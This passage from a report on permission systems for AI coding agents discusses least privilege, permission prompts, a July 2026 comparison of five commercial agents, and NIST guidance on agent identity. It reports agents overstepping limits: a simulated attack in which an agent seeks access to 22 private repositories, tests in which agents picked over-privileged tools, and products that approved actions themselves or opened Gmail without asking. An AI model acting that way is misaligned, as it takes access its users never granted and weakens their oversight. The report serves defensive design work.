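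These numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Nobody has yet shown that a model would choose the cheaper plan. The scheme also requires every credential to go through the issuer. If Alice's token remained in a readable `~/.npmrc`, the test script could use it at no cost, so elastic least privilege still needs a separate account or a sandbox beneath it.

AgenticOS is further from use, with no prototype or measurements. It removes fork, exec and the ordinary calls for opening files from the agent's environment, and offers specific operations such as `RunUnitTest` in their place. Hostile code could do much less there, but Alice's existing tools would need modification to run. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving suitable functions to AgenticOS gradually, and expect each operation to be slower than an ordinary system call.

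### When nobody knows in advance what the agent will need

A common objection is that least privilege requires a list of needs, but an agent's needs emerge as it works. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a broad GitHub token, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize one project's open issues. A narrower token would suit that task, but the next task may be to fix the code. South also writes that approving permissions in advance for a flexible agent conflicts with least privilege.

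The objection is stronger for the agent than for its subprocesses. Nobody can predict everything Alice will ask for this week, but `npm test` needs access to the project, some installed tools and perhaps one package, and those needs change little from day to day. Nono's separate policies for each tool rely on this predictability. Unfamiliar commands remain a problem, and the usual answer is that they can start with little authority and request more.

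Expanding permissions by request works only if someone reviews the requests carefully, and people who approve about 93% of prompts may not. Elastic least privilege would produce fewer prompts. In the simulated attack, the owner gets one prompt covering 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. That request looks odd when the task is to summarize public issues, but whether owners would notice is untested.

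It also helps if the agent requests no more privilege than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. The issuer or the kernel therefore has to set the limit instead of leaving it to the model.

### How five commercial agents ask

In July 2026, Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They tried the products in May and June and found that most either asked the user often or left decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could barely control.

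| Product | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Claude | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft |
| Claude Cowork | Users could not withdraw access to a folder within a session, and old sessions kept their access when reopened |
| Codex | AI review was off by default, but once on it covered every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Every action covered by a permission needed approval, with no way to grant it in advance |
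| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could set no permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking |

The Cowork result shows why expiry matters, because a permission granted for one afternoon's work may still apply when the user reopens the session weeks later. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards. None of the 21 required little work from the user while also defining rules precisely and enforcing them without AI judgement.

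Michael and Roesner could observe only the products' behaviour, since the code is closed, and the companies may have changed it since.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked many of the same questions but has not yet answered them. In its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (5 February 2026), NIST asks whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizations, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

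The public could comment on NIST's concept paper until 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, describes a demonstration at NIST's cybersecurity centre as planned, but NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls it a potential project whose scope depends on the feedback. There are no instructions for setting up an agent's account in the concept paper, which Otsuka and colleagues classify as giving direction but no implementation guidance.

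Six government agencies have issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. According to Anthropic, Australia's cybersecurity centre is the lead agency, and the others include America's CISA and Britain's NCSC. Anthropic recommends the guidance for matters beyond containment, such as governance and monitoring.
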